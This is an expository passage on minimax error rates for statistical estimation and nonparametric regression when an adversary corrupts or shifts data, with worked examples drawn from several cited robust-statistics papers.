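For the mean of a normal distribution in d dimensions with independent coordinates of variance 1, the minimax squared error is of order d/n or ε², whichever is larger. Tukey's median, the point with the greatest depth, achieves this rate for ε below 1/5. A point's depth is the smallest share of observations on one side of any hyperplane through it.

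Taking the median of each coordinate separately is more obvious than using Tukey's median, but it is much less robust to outliers. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, an adversary who puts the outliers far out in every coordinate at once shifts each median by 0.14 and the whole vector by 1.4, whereas the floor for this ε is at most 0.20 in any number of dimensions. If n = 10,000 and the constants are 1, Tukey's median keeps its ordinary error rate with up to √(nd) = 1,000 outliers, while the coordinatewise median keeps it with only up to √n = 100.

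The power of ε in the floor depends on the loss. Suppose each observation is a whole noisy curve on an interval, and the goal is to estimate the underlying function, which has Hölder smoothness β, with error measured in sup-norm. Chen and colleagues showed that the floor is then of order ε^(2β/(2β+1)). This is because adding a bump of width h and height h^β to the function shifts the distribution of the curves by a total variation distance of order h^(β+1/2), the bump's L_2 size. Setting this equal to ε gives a bump of height ε^(2β/(2β+1)). For β = 1 and ε = 0.01, the height is 0.046, so altering 1% of the curves can hide a bump more than four times as high as ε. The estimator that reaches this rate must be given the value of ε.

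### Small shifts to every observation

Suppose instead that the adversary can alter every observation, but each by at most r. If two distributions differ only by a shift of 2r, the adversary can make them identical by moving all the data from the lower one up by r and all the data from the higher one down by r. The modulus is therefore at least 2r, and it cannot be larger because such moves change an average by at most r. The floor for a mean is r, and the sample mean reaches it.

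*Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift* (Chao and Dobriban, 2023) studies a looser limit, which bounds the Wasserstein-2 distance. This restricts only the root-mean-square distance that the observations move, so the adversary can move some farther than r if it moves others less. The floor for estimating a mean is still r, because the average shift never exceeds the root-mean-square shift. In classification, however, limiting the average shift instead of each input's shift can raise the floor.

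Chao and Dobriban found the exact minimax squared error for the mean of a distribution in d dimensions whose total variance is at most dσ². It depends on how well the adversary can coordinate the shifts:

- r² + dσ²/n if it adds one constant shift to all observations;
- r² + dσ²/(n − 1) if it alters each observation independently of the others, provided r is above σ√d/(n − 1);
- (r + σ√(d/n))² if it sees the whole sample before acting.

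| Adversary (d = 1, σ = 1, r = 0.1) | Squared error, n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.0100 | 0.0001 |
| Constant shift | 0.0200 | 0.0101 |
| Independent alterations | 0.0201 | 0.0101 |
| Coordinated alterations | 0.0400 | 0.0121 |

An adversary who sees the sample can push the mean further in the direction of its existing error, so the sampling error and the shift add before squaring. A constant shift chosen in advance opposes the sampling error about half the time, so on average only the squares add. In every row except the first, the risk tends to the squared floor of 0.01.

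The sample mean is exactly optimal against all three adversaries for every r, but the median, which is best against a few outliers, is not. With a Wasserstein-2 limit of 0.05, an adversary can shift the median of standard normal data by about 0.27 by moving only the observations between 0 and 0.27 up to 0.27. Under the same limit, the mean shifts by at most 0.05.

In linear regression with altered outcomes, least squares is the counterpart of the sample mean. If the root-mean-square change in the outcomes is at most r, the minimax squared prediction error at the given inputs is (r + σ√(d/n))², where d is now the number of coefficients. Least squares attains this error exactly. Errors in the coefficients can be much larger if some combination of inputs barely varies in the data, because a small change in the outcomes then matches the effect of a large change in the coefficients.

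Under Wasserstein limits, the smallest achievable error can be of a larger order than both the ordinary rate and the squared modulus. Suppose the observations are uniform on an interval of length 1 with unknown centre. On clean data, the midpoint between the smallest and largest observations has a squared error of about 1/(2n²), because the edges of the interval are sharp. An adversary who alters observations independently can blur these edges over a width of order r^(2/3) by moving a share r^(2/3) of the data by about r^(2/3). This makes the centre harder to estimate, even though it does not make the data from two distant centres identical. Chao and Dobriban proved that the squared error is then at least 0.614·r^(2/3)/n. With r = 1/n, this bound is of order n^(−5/3), while the ordinary rate and the squared modulus are both of order n^(−2).

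Chao and Dobriban's upper and lower bounds for estimating a density at a point match only for some attack sizes. According to *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance* (2025), their work was probably the first on nonparametric estimation under Wasserstein shifts.

### Outliers and small shifts together

*Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (2024) studies adversaries who replace some observations and move the rest. For a normal mean with variance 1, the floors from the two attacks add up if each remaining observation can move by at most r. If two possible means are 0.28 + 2r apart, the adversary can shift the data by r in each case to reduce the gap to 0.28, then replace 10% of the data to make the two cases indistinguishable. The floor is therefore at least half the original gap, which is 0.14 + r, or 0.19 for r = 0.05.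 The median achieves this floor because moving every observation by at most r moves the median by at most r.

If r limits only the average shift, neither the mean nor the median is reliable. Outliers can move the mean without limit, and a small average shift concentrated on points near the centre of the data can move the median much farther than r.

### Regression with altered outcomes

In regression, the adversary can concentrate its changes in one region of the input space. Even if it alters only 1% of the training pairs, those may be most of the pairs near a particular input.

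Zhao and Wan (2024), in *Robust Nonparametric Regression under Poisoning Attack*, let the adversary see all the data and replace up to q of the n outcomes with any values. The function f satisfies the Hölder condition with β = 1, its size is bounded, and the density of the inputs lies between two positive constants. Up to logarithms, the minimax rates are

- (q/n)^(1/(d+1)) + n^(−1/(d+2)) in sup-norm;
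- (q/n)^((d+2)/(d+1)) + n^(−2/(d+2)) for average squared error.

The terms with q/n are the floors. Up to constants, they follow from the case where f is either zero or a cone of height and radius h. About n·h^d inputs fall under the cone. The cone changes their outcomes by at most h, which is small compared with the noise, so the distributions of an outcome with and without the cone overlap except for a share of order h. The adversary can hide the cone by replacing about n·h^d·h outcomes. Setting this number equal to q gives h = (q/n)^(1/(d+1)), which is one floor. The squared error is of order h² on a region of volume h^d, so its average is of order h^(d+2) = (q/n)^((d+2)/(d+1)), which is the other floor.

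Noise helps the adversary here. Without it, the adversary would have to replace a fixed share of the outcomes under the cone, so it could hide a cone of height only (q/n)^(1/d). With d = 2 and 1% of outcomes altered, the height is 0.1 without noise and 0.22 with it.

| Altered fraction q/n | Dimension d | Sup-norm floor | Root-mean-square floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.032 |
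| 0.01 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.046 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.66 | 0.081 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.0010 |
| 0.0001 | 2 | 0.046 | 0.0022 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 0.43 | 0.0066 |

These figures take all constants to be 1. In ten dimensions, cutting the altered fraction a hundredfold lowers the sup-norm floor by only a third, because few observations lie near any given point and the adversary needs to replace only a few to mislead the learner there. With n = 10,000 and d = 1, the floor reaches the estimation error when the adversary has altered about 20 outcomes for the sup norm and about 170 for average squared error.

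### Where a local estimator fails

Zhao and Wan's first estimator uses the outcomes within a window around x and returns the value with the smallest total loss over them. The loss is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones, which limits the influence of an extreme outcome. With a suitable window width, this estimator has the best sup-norm rate up to logarithmic factors.

For average squared error, the estimator is optimal only while q is at most about the larger of √n and n^(d/(d+2)). Beyond that, up to logarithms, the attack contributes error of order (q/n)^(4/3) in one dimension and q/n in two or more. The floor is of order (q/n)^(3/2) in one dimension and (q/n)^(4/3) in two. With d = 2 and q/n = 0.01, these rates are 0.01 for the estimator and about 0.002 for the floor.

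The estimator breaks down wherever the adversary has altered more than half the observations in the window. In one of Zhao and Wan's examples, 10,000 inputs are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and the window extends 0.05 to each side, so it holds about 1,000 observations. With 250 altered outcomes around each of two points, the estimate remains good. With 1,000 around each, it has a large false spike at both points. A wider window would remove the spikes but blur the estimate everywhere else.

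Their correction uses the smoothness of f instead. It replaces the estimate with the closest function that changes no faster than f can. This removes narrow spikes, which are too steep, and fills in values determined by the reliable ones around them. The correction measures closeness by average absolute distance, because squared distance would give tall spikes too much weight. The corrected estimator has nearly the best rate for every q, and it performed well in simulations under all three attacks they tried. However, it requires a bound on the slope of f and much more computation in high dimensions.

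### How many corrupted samples a smoothing spline tolerates

In *Adversarial Robustness of Nonparametric Regression*, Moradi, Akbarinodehi and Maddah-Ali (2025) studied smoothing splines, a standard method for a single input. A smoothing spline minimises the average squared residual plus λ times the integral of the squared second derivative. If q of the n training points are altered, the spline's error vanishes as n grows whenever q/n tends to zero, even if q itself grows. If q is a fixed fraction of n, no estimator's error vanishes.

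The spline is a weighted sum of the outcomes, with weights of order at most 1/(n·λ^(1/4)). The altered outcomes must lie between −M and M, so q of them can move the fit by at most about qM/(n·λ^(1/4)). With M and the noise level fixed, the average squared error is of order at most

λ + 1/(n·λ^(1/4)) + q²/(n²·λ^(1/2)).

For q up to n^0.4 (about 40 when n = 10,000), the best λ gives the ordinary rate n^(−4/5). For larger q, setting λ = (q/n)^(4/3) balances the first and last terms, and the error is of order (q/n)^(4/3).

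Without the limit M, a single altered outcome could move the spline arbitrarily far. Moradi and colleagues justify the limit by noting that a learner can easily detect and remove extreme values. They call the spline's robustness surprising because kernel regression, which takes a weighted average of nearby outcomes, can fail after a few alterations. But under the same limit, the argument about weights also works for kernel regression with a window of width λ^(1/4), so the robustness comes more from the limit than from the spline.

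Moradi and colleagues' lower bounds on the error due to the attack are (q/n)³ for average squared error and (q/n)² for squared sup-norm error, both far below the error the spline achieves. In their proof, the attacker hides a bump by altering every outcome under it, so the proof does not use the noise. The cone argument above gives a stronger bound. If the class bounds the integral of the squared second derivative, a bump of width h can be about h^(3/2) high, and hiding it takes about n·h·h^(3/2) alterations. With q alterations, the attacker can therefore hide a bump of height about (q/n)^(3/5).

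| Squared error, q above √n | Spline | Moradi and colleagues' lower bound | Lower bound using noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sup-norm | (q/n)^(6/5) | (q/n)² | (q/n)^(6/5) |
| Average | (q/n)^(4/3) | (q/n)³ | (q/n)^(8/5) |

In sup-norm, the spline therefore has the best possible rate when q is above √n. A gap remains for average error, but with constants set to 1 and q/n = 0.01, it is a factor of about 3 instead of more than 2,000.

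### Unequal corruption rates

Data often come from several sources, some more trustworthy than others. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, assume that the adversary controls each observation with its own probability, which the learner knows at least roughly. For the mean of a distribution within a ball of radius 1, the minimax squared error is of order

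min over t of (1/N(t) + t²),

where N(t) is the number of observations with a corruption rate of at most t. The learner can reach this rate by choosing the best t, discarding all observations with higher rates and averaging the rest. The discarded data could improve the result by at most a constant factor.

Suppose that 10,000 observations each have a 5% chance of corruption, and that the learner also has N observations known to be clean. Using all of them gives a squared error of about 0.0026, almost all of it from corruption. Using only the clean ones gives a squared error of 1/N, so the learner does better without the other 10,000 once N exceeds about 400.

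For a normal mean in d dimensions and for linear regression, the same method has an error of order d/N(t) + t² for the best choice of t. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved that this is optimal only up to a factor of √d, which is 10 for d = 100. They suspect that weighting observations by their reliability, instead of discarding some, could remove this factor.

### How the two kinds of floor differ

| | Altered new inputs | Altered training data |
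| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the attack | distance r | fraction ε of the data, or distance r if every observation can move |
| Information lost | which input the prediction is for | which function or distribution produced the data |
| Sup-norm floor for β = 1 | r | ε^(1/(d+1)) |
| Effect of more clean training data | leaves the floor unchanged | can lower or remove the floor |

When the training data are altered, clean observations supply the information that was lost, although they cannot reveal what an altered input originally was. A learner that can tell which observations are clean can ignore the rest, and the floor disappears. Otherwise, clean observations only lower ε, the fraction of the data that is altered. For example, adding 10,000 clean observations to 10,000 of which 10% are altered halves ε and lowers the floor for a normal mean from 0.14 to 0.066. If the adversary also alters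 10% of any new observations, collecting more data does not lower the floor.

An adversary who can alter only a fixed number of observations cannot prevent learning, because enough data will dilute the alterations. Boushehrian and Najafi (2025) proved this for a broad class of distribution families in *Robust Learnability of Sample-Compressible Distributions under Noisy or Adversarial Perturbations*. If the adversary can alter at most s observations and change each coordinate by at most C, the extra data needed grows no faster than s² and only logarithmically with C.

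A system may face both attacks. In sup-norm the earlier results still apply, because the bound for the plug-in estimator holds for any estimate f̂, including one from poisoned data. Suppose that β = 1 and that the adversary replaces q training outcomes and then shifts new inputs by up to r in any direction. Up to logarithms, the minimax risk is of order

r + (q/n)^(1/(d+1)) + n^(−1/(d+2)).

With d = 2, n = 10,000, r = 0.05 and 100 altered outcomes, the three terms are 0.05, 0.22 and 0.1. In this example, checking the training data would reduce the error more than protecting new inputs or collecting more data.
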